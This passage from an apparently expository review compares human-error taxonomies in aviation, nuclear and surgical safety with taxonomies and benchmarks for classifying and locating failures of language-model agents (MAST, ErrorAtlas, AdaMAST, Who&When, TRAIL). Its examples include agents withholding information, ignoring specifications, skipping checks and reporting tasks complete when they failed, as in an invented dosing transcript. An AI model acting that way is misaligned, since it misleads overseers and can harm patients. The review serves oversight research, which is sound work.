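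Results were worse in military air traffic control. In Olsen's *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists taught themselves the system from a workbook, then classified the findings of 14 incident reports. Agreement on the categories was low in both groups, so a professional background in human error apparently did not help much.

In 2015 Shappell, Wiegmann and a colleague published a review of the reliability studies. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review had listed three studies of the 147-code version as evidence that it was reliable. One was O'Connor's experiment, and the others tested trained raters and simulated accident boards. According to Burnham, overall agreement was acceptable in all three only because raters rejected so many codes that clearly did not apply.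 Burnham also wrote that, of the six studies in the review that specifically tested reliability, five were negative and the sixth had only two raters. The Air Force had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the labels were unreliable.

Shappell replied to Burnham that users added the fine codes, which are not part of HFACS. Shappell thought the military would have done better to reduce the 147 codes than to abandon the framework. Shappell also listed weaknesses in some of the studies, including untrained raters, small numbers of accidents, and asking people to find the causes before classifying them.

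Burnham is right about the overall figures, which mostly measure how easy it is to reject irrelevant codes. But without the 147-code version, Burnham's count shrinks to three studies, two of them negative. It also omits Ergai and colleagues' much larger experiment, which appeared after the review. The evidence suggests that trained people can apply most of the broad categories fairly consistently when someone else has identified the causes.

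### Why agreement varies so much

HERA-JANUS is a European scheme for classifying errors in air traffic control, with more than 350 categories in seven groups. Isaac, Lyons and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique*, first tested it on 27 specialists, who classified errors from real incident reports. On average, 78% of them gave the most common answer for the broad type of error. This fell to 42% for the psychological mechanism and 38% for the particular failure of information processing behind it.

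The kappas in that test were between 0.13 and 0.30, which is poor agreement by Isaac and colleagues' own threshold of 0.40 or below. They nevertheless describe agreement as high, partly because it was statistically significant, but significance shows only that agreement was better than chance. Everyone who used the technique said they trusted it reasonably well, so users' confidence was not a good guide to their consistency.

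At the other extreme, SICNESS, a tool for classifying non-technical errors in surgery, has only four categories: communication and teamwork, decision-making, situational awareness, and leadership. Ey, Kollias and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, tried it on summaries of patients' deaths in which a surgeon had already flagged a concern about the care. In the final round, of about 430 deaths, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether there had been a non-technical error, and between 0.79 and 0.92 on the four categories. This agreement is excellent, but both reviewers co-wrote the paper and had similar training, so reviewers at other hospitals might not match it.

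The studies used different statistics, so the results in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Categories | Training | Did raters receive the causes or errors ready-made? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 147 | 2 hours | No | Below the threshold for every code that most raters chose |
| Isaac and colleagues, first test | Over 350, in seven groups | 1 day, plus practice cases | Yes | Kappa 0.13–0.30 |
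| Olsen | HFACS categories | Workbook | Yes | Low |
| Ergai and colleagues | 19 | 2 days | Yes | Acceptable overall; low for five categories |
| Ey and colleagues | 4 | Earlier courses and research | No, but a surgeon had flagged each case | Kappa 0.79–0.92 |

People seem to agree a good deal less when a taxonomy has more categories. Part of this is arithmetic, since two people choosing at random will agree half the time with two equally likely options and one time in twenty with twenty. But Ergai, using statistics that correct for chance, found that the same people looking at the same causes agreed better on which of the four HFACS levels a cause belonged to than on which of the 19 categories.

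More training probably helps too, though the evidence is less clear. Isaac and colleagues ran a second test with seven investigators and safety managers who had taken a five-day course and analysed at least seven incidents each. Agreement rose to 65% on the psychological mechanism and 60% on information processing. However, the developers had revised the technique since the first test, the incidents were different, and there were no kappas.

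Giving raters the causes makes a study easier to interpret, but it also makes their job easier than an investigator's. Isaac and colleagues marked the errors in advance because they could not otherwise tell whether people disagreed about the label or were looking at different errors. An investigator has to find the causes as well as label them. Suppose two investigators notice the same cause in 70% of accidents and, when they do, agree on its label 80% of the time. They will notice the same cause and label it the same way in only 56% of accidents, though agreement would be 80% in a study of labelling alone. Even when given the causes or errors, Olsen's raters and those in the first HERA-JANUS test disagreed a great deal about how to label them.

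None of the studies varied these three conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. The safest choice for a new taxonomy is probably a few categories with little overlap, but broad categories are less informative. A hospital that learns it had 40 decision-making errors last year still has to read the cases to find out what to change. The US military added its fine codes to solve this problem, but this made the labels less reliable.

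*Towards Human Factor Taxonomy with Cognitive Generic Terms* (Baziuk et al., 2014) reports that the Australian Defence Force had a similar experience when it extended HFACS with 155 descriptors. Raters tended to reuse a few favourite descriptors, often taking them at face value. Their ratings were not acceptably consistent, either between raters or when the same rater repeated the task.

Examples may be a better way to add detail. After a first round with SICNESS, Ey and colleagues collected 50 typical errors, had an expert panel assign each to one of the four categories, and added them to the tool. Agreement then improved on five of six measures, although kappa for situational awareness fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The cases and one of the two reviewers had also changed between rounds, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. Shappell's reply to Burnham suggests another compromise,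 which is to use fine codes to record each accident's details and judge reliability on the broad categories above them.

A taxonomy can also lack a category for what went wrong. Baziuk and colleagues cite a study of 60 diving accidents in which only 38 of 69 human causes fit into HFACS. O'Connor and others examined 263 US Navy diving accidents and found no uses of the category for crew resource management, a term familiar in aviation but not among Navy divers. A taxonomy that works in one field therefore needs to be tested again in another.

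### Predicting what operators will do

A fair test of methods for estimating error probabilities must compare their estimates with real behaviour. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) was the first major study to do this for reactor accidents. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through emergencies in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Without seeing the results, thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks and why. Their methods included versions of THERP, HEART and CREAM.

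The emergencies came in easy and hard versions. In one, a tube in a steam generator ruptured, and the crew had to find the leaking generator and isolate it. Every crew did so in the easy version. In the hard version, some of the radiation readings that normally point to the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not find and isolate the generator as the task required.

The analysts' predictions for the same task typically differed by a factor of up to 100 in the tube-rupture emergencies and about 10 in emergencies where the steam generators lost their water supply. These ranges exclude the highest and lowest prediction for each task. Many teams underestimated the hardest tasks, where a warning would be most useful. No method was consistently the best, or even consistently cautious, so the NRC warns against assuming that any of them will err on the safe side.

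Some analysts described a difficulty correctly but did not raise their estimate of the error probability to match. Others assumed that good written procedures would keep crews on track, and overlooked how much thinking the crews still had to do while following them. In the hard version of the water-supply emergency, two of the three gauges showing the water level in the steam generators were wrong. Some crews were so absorbed in the steps for restoring the supply that they did not question the readings.

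Seven of ten crews in that version failed to start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry, but all seven started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had followed THERP's rules for dependence and expected the first failure to make a second more likely. But the crews received new information as conditions changed, and they recovered. This result is a reason for caution about assuming that one error will lead to another.

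The simulator data were also limited, because if none of ten crews fails a task, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.17. The data could therefore show that predictions for hard tasks were far too low, but not which of several low predictions for an easy task was right.

Only one method in the Norwegian study was used by more than one team, so the NRC could not easily separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, gave each of four methods to two or three teams. The nine teams visited an American plant and interviewed its trainers, then predicted how four of its crews would perform. Most teams ranked the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty, and the estimates of teams using the same method were usually within a factor of about ten of one another.

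But teams with similar estimates often had different reasons for them. One team might attribute most of the risk to diagnosing the problem, while another using the same method attributed it to carrying out the response. Forester and colleagues point out that such teams would draw different safety lessons. The first would presumably recommend clearer displays, and the second simpler controls. For an overseer choosing a remedy, this disagreement is more serious than a tenfold difference in the estimates.

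Two of the teams used the shortened version of THERP. One followed its guidance closely, while the other went beyond it and worked out how complications in each scenario might mislead the operators. Where the two disagreed on what would drive performance, the second team's account tended to be closer to what the crews did. The analysts' understanding of the situation seems to have contributed more to the predictive success than the method did.

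### From labels to remedies

Even a correct label can lead to the wrong remedy if one error caused another. In an example from Ey and colleagues, a junior doctor mistakes necrotising fasciitis, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue, for cellulitis, a more common skin infection. The doctor therefore does not call the consultant urgently, surgery comes too late, and the patient dies. A reviewer could correctly record both a failure of situational awareness and a failure of communication. But a communication workshop would do little good, because the doctor did not know there was anything urgent to communicate. Ey and colleagues call the misdiagnosis the primary error and the missing call a resultant error, and recommend aiming remedies at the primary one. They did not report whether reviewers agree on which errors are primary and which are resultant.

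The researchers also did not test whether remedies chosen with the tool save lives. They write that earlier programmes to improve surgeons' non-technical skills have raised surgeons' confidence and technical skill but largely failed to improve results for patients. They hope a better understanding of the errors will lead to better programmes.

The other studies of agreement did not test remedies either. The closest they came was a survey in which three-quarters of trained HERA-JANUS users said it helped them with recommendations more than their previous method had. That is encouraging, but the survey recorded users' opinions and did not count accidents. The Halden study offers little more support because the NRC found that most of the methods give no specific guidance on how to reduce errors.

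In a proper test, some hospitals or squadrons would choose remedies by error category while similar ones relied on ordinary judgement, and researchers would compare the accidents that followed. Serious accidents are rare, so the trial would need many sites and several years, which may be one reason researchers have mostly settled for measuring agreement.

### Does naming an error explain it?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and others object, more fundamentally, that naming an error does not explain it. Suppose an air traffic controller sends two aircraft to the same altitude and an investigator concludes that the controller "lost situational awareness". If the only evidence for this is that the controller overlooked the second aircraft, the label just repeats what happened in more technical language. It may also make investigators think they are finished before they have asked what was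 on the controller's screen, how many aircraft the controller was handling, or why the second one was easy to miss. Baziuk and colleagues report a narrower criticism from the psychologist David O'Hare, who says that the classical taxonomies describe what an operator did but not why.

The simulator studies give this objection some support. "Failed to notice the water level" would accurately describe the error some of the Halden crews made, but the plant would need an account of the faulty gauges and the demanding procedure to know what to fix. The NRC found that methods built around such accounts were more directly useful for reducing error, though not necessarily more accurate in estimating its probability, than methods that mainly rate a list of conditions.

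Defenders of classification can reply that a label is only meant to be a starting point. Mussulman and White, writing in a US Naval Safety Center magazine, describe HFACS as the first step in managing risk, with remedies to follow once the data show where the problems are. One crew that overlooks a gauge may have been unlucky, but if 40 crews overlook it, someone should examine the gauge, and only a system that files those cases together would reveal the pattern. This is a good reply as long as someone does investigate and people file the cases consistently enough for the count to be reliable.

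Analysts can also disagree when they use methods without error labels. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examined three such methods, which map how the parts of a whole system contributed to an accident. Thirty safety practitioners analysed a crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They were given a list of contributing factors to place within the system, and for some methods they also had to draw the links between them. On all three methods, their analyses correlated only weakly to moderately with one another.

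The objection is also much stronger against some labels than others. "Checklist error" means only that something went wrong with a checklist, which an investigator can confirm from a cockpit recording. "Complacency" is meant to describe a state of mind, and the evidence for it is often just the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Yet more of O'Connor's aviators chose "complacency" for the helicopter accident (80%) than "checklist error" for the aeroplane accident (71%), so people can readily agree on a label that explains very little.

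## How are taxonomies of model reasoning errors built?

Researchers mostly build taxonomies of model reasoning errors from examples of failure. Some collect the examples from published studies, some read transcripts themselves, and some have a language model read the transcripts. They rely on examples because no theory of how language models reason is as settled as the theory of how people perceive, plan and act that Rasmussen and Reason could use to define their error types.

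### From published studies

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on how models fail at reasoning and sorts it along two axes. One axis is the kind of reasoning a task requires, which can be informal (intuitive and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (reasoning about the physical world, including written questions about it).

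The second axis is the kind of failure. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks. One is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot work out that B is A. Application-specific limitations affect one area, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs. A model told that Mary doesn't know the crisps she is buying are mouldy may correctly answer that she is unaware of the mould, then predict that she will report it to the cashier. Robustness issues are inconsistent answers to versions of the same question. If two people each spend nine hours on home maintenance, models are more likely to answer "more" when asked whether the second person spends more time than the first, and "less" when asked whether the second person spends less.

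The first axis is easy to apply because it depends only on the task. The second comes closer to identifying the cause of an error. For example, most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, and researchers have traced the reversal curse to this way of learning. Song and colleagues note that BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, does not have the problem.

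But an overseer cannot classify a failure on the second axis from a single transcript, because one wrong answer shows only that the model failed once. Someone would have to reword the question to test whether the failure is a robustness issue, and try quite different tasks to test whether it is fundamental.

The categories on that axis also overlap. Song and colleagues call them mutually exclusive but describe cognitive biases as both fundamental failures and robustness issues. "Fundamental" refers to where a failure comes from and how widely it appears, while "robustness" refers to how it manifests, so one failure can be both.

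A survey also reflects the methods and gaps of the papers it covers. According to Song and colleagues, research on a failure typically begins with a simple test that exposes it, followed by larger evaluations. This is a good way to show that a failure exists, but it gives little idea of how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature has neglected long, interactive tasks, which is a serious gap for anyone overseeing agents.

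### From transcripts read by experts

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started from transcripts to build MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They studied systems in which several agents with different roles work on a task together. One of these, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester.

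Six experts first examined 150 transcripts of programming and mathematics tasks from five systems. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers begin without categories. The researchers describe each failure as they find it, compare it with earlier ones, and group similar descriptions until they find no new kinds of failure in new transcripts.

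The draft taxonomy then went through three rounds of testing. In each round, three annotators independently labelled five transcripts and discussed their disagreements. They then rewrote definitions and added, merged or removed categories. The discussions alone took about ten hours. By the final rounds, the average agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.88.

This agreement is far higher than the 0.13 to 0.30 that air traffic specialists reached with HERA-JANUS. However, it was measured on at most 15 transcripts, by three people who had spent hours settling what the definitions meant, so it is not clear that outsiders would agree as closely. The team also applied the finished definitions to two systems that were not used to develop them, and reached a kappa of 0.79.

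Experts could not read all 1,642 transcripts from seven systems at this pace, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as a judge to label them. Its agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.58 without worked examples and 0.77 with them. With examples, its accuracy was 94%, partly because most categories are absent from any given transcript. It still missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked 17% of the failures it reported.

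MAST has 14 categories in three groups. The table gives the three most common in each.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common categories |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting away from the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
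| Task verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages for all 14 categories add up to about 100, so they seem to be shares of the failures recorded, not of the transcripts. Some categories are rare, such as information withholding, at 0.85%. In one case, an agent had the username format required for a login but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which repeatedly failed to log in.

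Most of MAST's 14 categories describe how a failure looks, while the names of the groups suggest causes, for which the evidence is weaker. An agent may disobey a specification because the system is badly designed, but Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the user's instructions may have been unclear or the model too weak to follow them. The largest category under inter-agent misalignment is acting against one's own reasoning, which an agent working alone can also do. The team probably grouped failures this way because it deliberately focused on those that better system design might reduce. That focus also makes MAST less suitable as a general catalogue of reasoning errors.

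### From wrong answers sorted by a language model

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, left both the reading and the sorting to a language model. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is a general taxonomy that they made with it. They sampled about a tenth of the wrong answers that 83 models had given on 35 sets of test questions, or roughly 7,000 failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then did the analysis in five steps:

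1. Read the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. List what a correct answer requires and check the wrong answer against each item.
3. Find the first major error and give it a short label in free wording.
4. Group the labels into no more than 25 defined categories, revising these as each new batch of labels comes in.
5. Assign every label to one category, then repeat the grouping inside each category to get finer layers.

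One question was what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's uses and risks, but left out the inactive ingredients in the reference answer. The analyst model labelled this "Omission of Required Ingredient List", which falls under the broader category "missing required element". It is debatable whether this is a reasoning error, since many people asking the question would be satisfied with the active ingredient.

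The third step resembles the advice of Ey and colleagues to focus on the primary error in a surgical case. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that an early mistake tends to cause errors in the steps after it. The drawback is that ErrorMap discards any later, independent error, including a failure to check the result.

ErrorAtlas has 17 main categories, most of them named after the skill that failed. The most common were missing required elements (15.6%), misinterpreted specifications (11.5%), logical reasoning errors (9.1%), incorrect identification (9.0%) and computation errors (8.5%).

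Sorting errors by what went wrong can show that a test measures something other than its designers intended. On three difficult exams that mainly test reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were more often miscalculations, miscounts or omissions. The first axis of the survey by Song and colleagues classifies the task, so it would not reveal this.

However, the frequencies depend heavily on the choice of tests. Of the 35 test sets, 14 test calling software functions and 8 are medical. On the three difficult exams, logical reasoning errors made up 35% of failures and missing elements only 8%. The overall figure of 15.6% for missing elements is therefore a poor guide to how often models leave things out in everyday use.

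The results also depend on the analyst. When the team reworded the prompts and used a larger sample, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller model and half the original sample, only 52% did, though it is unclear which change mattered more. The free-wording labels were less stable than the categories. When the team reworded the prompt for labelling individual errors and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals, a quarter described a different error.

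### A separate taxonomy for each system

ErrorAtlas is a single list of errors for all models. With AdaMAST, Cemri and colleagues (2026) generate a new list for each system of agents from its own transcripts. The three groups described earlier, which sort errors by where the fix belongs, are system-level (the software around the agents), role-specific (one agent's part in the work) and domain-specific (knowledge of the task).

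A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, first reads a sample of transcripts to identify the subject matter, the agents' roles and how they pass work to one another. An ordinary program searches for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and tool errors. The model then drafts categories for each of the three groups, removes duplicates, checks that every category is in the right group, and looks for gaps and remaining overlaps. Over 203 runs, the median number of categories fell from 24 to 20 during this process. The finished lists had between 6 and 54 categories.

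For the system-level and domain-specific categories, the model first proposes failures that are likely in the kind of system being studied, then keeps those that the transcripts support. This probably favors familiar problems over unfamiliar ones. Role-specific categories come entirely from the transcripts, because nobody can list a role's failures before knowing that the role exists. A competitive-programming system with solvers, reviewers and classifiers produced 13 role-specific categories, while a mathematics system without distinct roles produced none.

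The acceptance test automates the rounds that the MAST team carried out by hand. Four model annotators independently look for errors in the same five transcripts, which the drafting model has not used. They keep the errors that at least two of them found, assign each to one of the three groups and to a specific category, and discuss their category choices for up to two rounds. The taxonomy passes if the average kappa between pairs of annotators is at least 0.75 and its coverage of the errors is at least 0.70. Otherwise the program merges, adds or relabels categories and repeats the test, for up to five rounds.

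This test is easier to pass than it sounds. The required kappa applies only to the three broad groups, so a taxonomy could pass even if the annotators often chose different categories within the same group. In the human studies, people agreed better on the four levels of HFACS than on the categories inside them. The annotators also settle which errors exist before classifying them, which removes one of the main sources of disagreement in a real investigation.

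### Where one failure would go

The four taxonomies classify errors by different criteria, so they would give quite different descriptions of the dosing failure, in which a model stated a limit of 240 mg and then answered 270 mg.

| Taxonomy | What it mainly sorts by | Likely place for the dosing failure |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' survey | Kind of task, then breadth, origin and stability of the failure | Formal reasoning: a failure to combine steps that the model can do separately |
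| MAST | Visible form, grouped by supposed cause | Acting against its own reasoning, incomplete checking, or both |
| ErrorAtlas | Skill that failed first | Logical reasoning error or missing required element |
| AdaMAST | Place of the remedy | System-level, if the remedy is a limit check in the surrounding software |

None of these placements is wrong, but they make results hard to combine. An overseer could not learn from any of the published frequencies how often models ignore limits they have just stated, because each taxonomy would group such cases with others.

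Only AdaMAST's placement points directly to a fix, but annotators must choose a remedy before they can assign the label, as with Kletz's category of errors that training could prevent. An annotator who thinks of a limit check will file the failure in a different group from one who thinks of giving the model more guidance about dosing.

### One general list or many?

Cemri and colleagues argue that no general list can anticipate the failures of a particular system. As evidence, they compare the AdaMAST taxonomies for six domains, including competitive programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and a simulated marketplace. Their measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of categories that two lists share divided by the number of different categories in the two lists combined:

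Jaccard index = shared categories / (categories in list A + categories in list B − shared categories)

The overlap score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average across all pairs of domains was 0.14, which is about what two lists of 20 categories would score if they shared five (5 / (20 + 20 − 5)). When Cemri and colleagues reduced the categories to broad families, such as looping or breaking a required format, the average rose to 0.50.

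The lists would differ somewhat even if every domain had the same failures, because a language model does not produce exactly the same list twice. The ErrorMap reruns give a rough estimate of this variation: converted to the same index, the figure is about 0.8 for the run with a larger sample and 0.5 for the run with a smaller model. The figure of 0.14 for the domains is well below both, so most of the difference between them is probably real. The comparison is approximate because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues matched their categories by hand.

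But the instructions also influenced the results. AdaMAST reserves one of its three groups for failures specific to the domain and another for failures specific to a role, so much of each list was bound to differ from the others. ErrorMap's prompts have the opposite effect, because they tell the model to prefer general categories such as "factual error" to specific ones such as "incorrect anatomical knowledge". The average overlap for AdaMAST's system-level categories alone is 0.47. Two of the domains, university-level science questions and the simulated marketplace, had identical system-level lists.

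A general taxonomy can still identify problems specific to one system. Using MAST's categories, Cemri and colleagues found that ChatDev, which simulates a software company, did not recognise that its task was complete in 94 of 100 transcripts when running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. MetaGPT, a similar system, had this problem in only three of 100 transcripts with the same model. An engineer working on ChatDev could therefore choose this problem to fix first without building a custom taxonomy.

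A general list can miss failures for which it has no category, as HFACS did with many causes of diving accidents. MAST's kappa of 0.79 on unfamiliar systems does not rule this out, because annotators can agree perfectly on the categories they have and still leave something important unlabelled. One AdaMAST taxonomy, built for a programming system, includes the failure of choosing an algorithm too slow for the problem's limits. MAST could record this as disobeying the specification or as poor checking, but an engineer would learn little about the algorithm from either label.

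The custom lists have had a modest advantage over MAST in some tests, about two to three percentage points on a set of software repairs. The lists also change over time. AdaMAST's list for a system for solving olympiad problems went from 36 categories to 16 while a program repeatedly redesigned the system. These changes keep the list relevant, but an overseer who wants to know whether failures are becoming rarer has to keep the categories fixed during the comparison.

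Combining fixed and generated categories may be the best compromise. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) chose six broad categories in advance and used language models to derive finer ones from 3,211 failed debates between agents. People then removed redundant categories and made the names clearer. The broad categories alone would have helped little in choosing a remedy, because 94.9% of the failed debates contained some failure to recover from or correct an error. A finer category, sticking with a wrong framing of the question, appeared in about 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

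Pitre and colleagues also checked whether the taxonomy was missing any categories. They had three annotators describe what went wrong in 200 debates before seeing the taxonomy, then matched the descriptions to its categories. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% fitted one of the finer categories and 98.1% fitted a broad one. The researchers did the matching themselves and may have been generous, but this check can reveal missing categories, while kappa only measures agreement between annotators.

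### Categories from older models

Many of the failures used to build these taxonomies come from models that are now well out of date. The survey by Song and colleagues draws heavily on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early reasoning models such as o1. The experts who built MAST read transcripts from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ErrorAtlas includes Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B among its 83 models. AdaMAST draws on more recent models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, although these too have successors. Pitre and colleagues used open models, several of them small and old, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

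The failure frequencies in a taxonomy probably go out of date faster than its definitions. When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, it lost track of the conversation history in 46 of 100 transcripts. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this happened once, but needless repetition still appeared in 96 transcripts, compared with 97 for CodeLlama. An overseer could reasonably use MAST as a first checklist for a new system, but would have to count the failures again before deciding which ones to monitor.

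The label "fundamental" needs the same kind of retesting, because it implies that a failure will persist until developers change how they build or train models. Song and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent set of difficult cases and testing each new generation of models on it. If a failure labeled fundamental disappeared without a change in design or training, it would need a different label.

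## Can the step where the reasoning went wrong be found?

A rater has to find an error before categorizing it. An agent's transcript may have dozens or hundreds of steps, and a rater who picks the wrong step will probably pick the wrong category too, however clear the definitions are. People also use "where it went wrong" to mean at least three different steps, so two raters can disagree because they are looking for different steps.

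### Three meanings of "where it went wrong"

In this invented transcript, two agents handle a prescription for the 18 kg child from the dosing case.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first agent opens the child's record and notes the weight, 18 kg |
| 2 | It notes the child's age as 8, although the record says 6 |
| 3 | It looks up the medicine: 15 mg per kilogram, at most 240 mg per dose |
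| 4 | It multiplies 18 by 15 and enters a dose of 270 mg |
| 5 | A second agent, whose job is to check orders, confirms the multiplication and approves the dose |
| 6 | The first agent sends the order and reports that the task is complete |
| 7 | The pharmacy's software rejects the order because the dose is over the maximum |

The first error is the wrong age in step 2. It did no harm because the dose depends on weight, so correcting the age would not have saved the order. The decisive step, the one whose correction would have saved the run, is step 4. The failure becomes visible only at step 7. A rater who stopped at step 2 would record a misread document instead of the dropped constraint in step 4.

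Step 5 complicates this, because a proper check there would also have saved the order. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Failure was not inevitable at step 4, since the second agent had yet to check the order, so by this definition the decisive step is step 5. Both readings are reasonable, but an engineer who chose step 4 would fix the prescribing agent, while one who chose step 5 would fix the checking agent.

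The step where the failure becomes visible can come long after the others. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey of agent failures, notes that an ordinary program often stops with an error at the point of failure, while an agent may carry on for many steps after a bad decision. Sometimes the transcript contains no visible failure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. Without the pharmacy's software, the invented transcript would also have ended on such a step, a completed order.

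### Finding every error

One way to avoid choosing between these steps is to look for all the errors. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with software debugging experience do this in 148 transcripts of agents answering research questions or repairing software. They found 841 errors, about 5.7 per transcript. Some of these were partly caused by the researchers, who gave the software-repair agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

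On the benchmark's strictest measure, a model judge must identify both the location and the category of an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model when the benchmark was released, scored 18.3% on the research transcripts and 5.0% on the longer software transcripts. Deshpande and colleagues summarise these results as 11%.

Newer models have not done better when they read a whole transcript at once. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 this way and got 14.6% on the research transcripts and 1.4% on the software ones. When they had the same model judge each step separately and added checks on the run as a whole, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. The team was testing its own method and works for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools.

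The improvement is probably real, but these scores count only the errors a judge reports. A judge that reported one obvious error per transcript and missed the rest could score 100%. The gain was much smaller on a measure that penalises missed errors but ignores their location. Scores on that measure rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on the research transcripts and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the software ones.

When GPT-5.4 read whole research transcripts, it may have done little better at locating errors than a judge that flagged steps at random. The annotators found errors in 575 of the benchmark's 1,987 recorded steps, or 29%, and 29.2% of the steps GPT-5.4 flagged were ones the annotators had marked.

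### Finding the decisive step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests only whether a method can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed them in the other 58. The best early methods found the right step in 25.5% of the runs with algorithm-assembled teams and 8.8% of those with human-designed teams. By October 2026 the best published scores were 52% and 28%, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

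They compared these scores with rules that ignore the content of a transcript. Always naming the first step as the error is right for 16% of the runs by algorithm-assembled teams, and always naming the last step is right for 12% of the other runs. The early score of 8.8% is lower than both, while the best recent methods score clearly higher.

Who&When also lacks information that an engineer would normally have, because it records each agent's outputs but not the instructions and messages the agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that this made the cause of failure impossible to identify reliably in at least 21% of cases. They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems with the inputs included. With the full record, their best method for reading transcripts found the right step in 30.3% of cases and the right component of the system in 65.9%. When they removed the inputs and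 the description of the system, the method's score for the step fell to 17%. Letting the judge rerun parts of the task to test its guesses raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3%.

For those results, the judge also had the correct answer to the task, which an overseer of live work seldom has. Without that answer, the scores for finding the faulty step were 26.1% from reading and 27.6% with reruns.

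Many failures have no decisive step in the strict sense. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service runs by one model. After each change the agent made to the company's database, they checked whether the right actions could still complete the task. Only 66 runs (11.1%) included a change that made the task impossible to complete. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. This share of runs with an irreversible change varies with the type of task, from 2.3% for this model's retail tasks to 87.4% for another model's telecoms tasks.

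When an agent gives up, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where it gave up, which is usually at or near the end. Always naming the last step therefore matched their labels between 67% and 96% of the time on three of their five sets of runs. On one set, a model judge matched only 41% of the labels, mostly because it was using a different definition, and this rose to 85% once its instructions explained the labelling rule.

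If an agent succeeds on a single rerun with one step corrected, that is weak evidence that the step caused the original failure, because agents behave differently from run to run. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, restarted failed attempts at a set of maths problems from the middle. When they changed nothing, 42.1% succeeded. When they first corrected a local error, 49.4% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

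*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the problem by planting the error. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts a mistake, and lets the agent continue. It keeps the run only if the agent then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failures in which the responsible step is known, though planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

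### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, found that the models of the time were poor at locating reasoning mistakes but could often fix them once told where they were. The finding about locating mistakes now needs qualifying, because results depend heavily on the kind of work and its length.

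Mathematical solutions are among the easier cases. Naagarajan and Streif included 2,221 of them from ProcessBench, a benchmark that marks the first wrong step in each solution. In only six of their 30 comparisons across maths and agent transcripts did a method clearly beat the rules that ignore content, and in all six the method was a judge of maths solutions. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step without a judge, but there is no equivalent check for an agent's decision to search one website rather than another.

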